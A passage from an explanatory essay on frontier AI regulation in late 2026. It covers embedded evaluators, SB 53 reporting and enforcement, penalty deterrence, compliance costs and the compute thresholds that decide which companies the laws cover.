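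Less than three weeks after Anthropic signed the accord, its co-founder Jack Clark again called for legislation, so he evidently doesn't think self-policing is enough. He compared the lack of legislation to letting a race car loose at night without brakes, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already proposed independent testing before release. Such testing would also miss a model that was never released.

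Embedded evaluators are more promising. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator at Alder could know about the training run in January and watch how staff used the model from April. None of the state laws would give outsiders that much information so early.

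It isn't clear whether either company has let an embedded evaluator start, or on what terms. The nearest precedents are METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were useful but temporary. The terms of a permanent arrangement would determine its value:

- whether the evaluator can see models before staff use them widely, and the records of training runs;
- whether employees can talk to the evaluator without asking permission;
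- whether the evaluator can publish a warning or alert a government if the company objects;
- who can end the arrangement, and whether they have to explain why.

People at OpenAI may find it hard to speak freely after the autumn's dismissals. An evaluator who can see every model but can't get frank answers from the people who built them will miss a lot.

### The record after eleven months

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by the start of December 2026. On the standard schedule, each large developer would have sent California three summaries by the end of September, with a fourth due around the end of the year. There is no good public evidence of how many arrived, whether any were late or whether they were informative. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state must limit access to officials with a specific need to see them.

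The first official reports, due from 1 January 2027, will help only a little. The Office of Emergency Services must publish combined and anonymised information about critical incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for warnings from employees. Neither has to cover the quarterly summaries. Because there are so few large developers, officials may also have to be very vague to avoid identifying the company involved. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Both can include other information that officials consider relevant to safety, so those states could publish how many summaries they received.

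The case of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the law does little to speed up public knowledge. SB 53 lets developers wait until release, so Anthropic didn't break the rule by publishing the system card 42 days after its staff began using the model widely. If Anthropic reports at the end of each calendar quarter, Californian officials could have read about the model on 31 March, but an accidental leak had already revealed it to the public by then.

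The system cards that companies published in 2026 contain useful detail about dangerous behaviour and safety tests. Most of that detail isn't a result of SB 53, because leading developers already published such documents. Like the framework that Anthropic proposed, the law mainly makes it harder for them to stop. A developer must publish a report for a new model, and if it materially changes its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can still weaken the framework, for example by dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in its own safety policy, if it explains why.

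There is no good evidence yet on enforcement either. A penalty in California requires a civil action by the Attorney General, so a fine would be on the public record even though the summaries aren't. The New York and Illinois Acts don't take effect until 2027. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

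The American penalties look too small to deter a large company. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to report alarming results, reporting them had an expected cost of $105 million, mostly because it might lead to a pause. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine adds $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding them. For Alder, with revenue of $5 billion, the largest European fine would be $150 million, and a one-in-ten chance of paying it would add $15 million. That is still much less than $105 million, but a company also has to consider lawsuits, lost customers and employees who might talk.

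Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost of compliance. It is probably low for companies that already write safety frameworks and system cards. If it came to $5 million a year, a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1 percent of its revenue, and Alder would spend 0.1 percent. Audits in Illinois will add to the cost, as will the fees that New York and Illinois charge developers to fund the programmes. If the laws cover only a few companies, each will pay a large share of those fees.

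No major developer is known to have moved because of these laws, and moving out of state would achieve little. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which means nearly every major developer in the world. A company that sold nothing in those states would have a stronger argument that the laws didn't apply to it. Splitting a company into parts wouldn't avoid the laws, because the revenue test includes affiliates' revenue.

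Trimming a training run to stay under a threshold would be much harder to detect. Even Epoch AI's best estimates of training compute are far too rough to reveal a cut of a few percent. Analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, up from a handful today. A much lower count could mean that companies were avoiding the threshold or that they had found ways to train with less compute.

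California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The law requires the department to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify, while revenue is easier to verify if a company has public accounts. But a revenue test would still miss a well-funded company that sells nothing.
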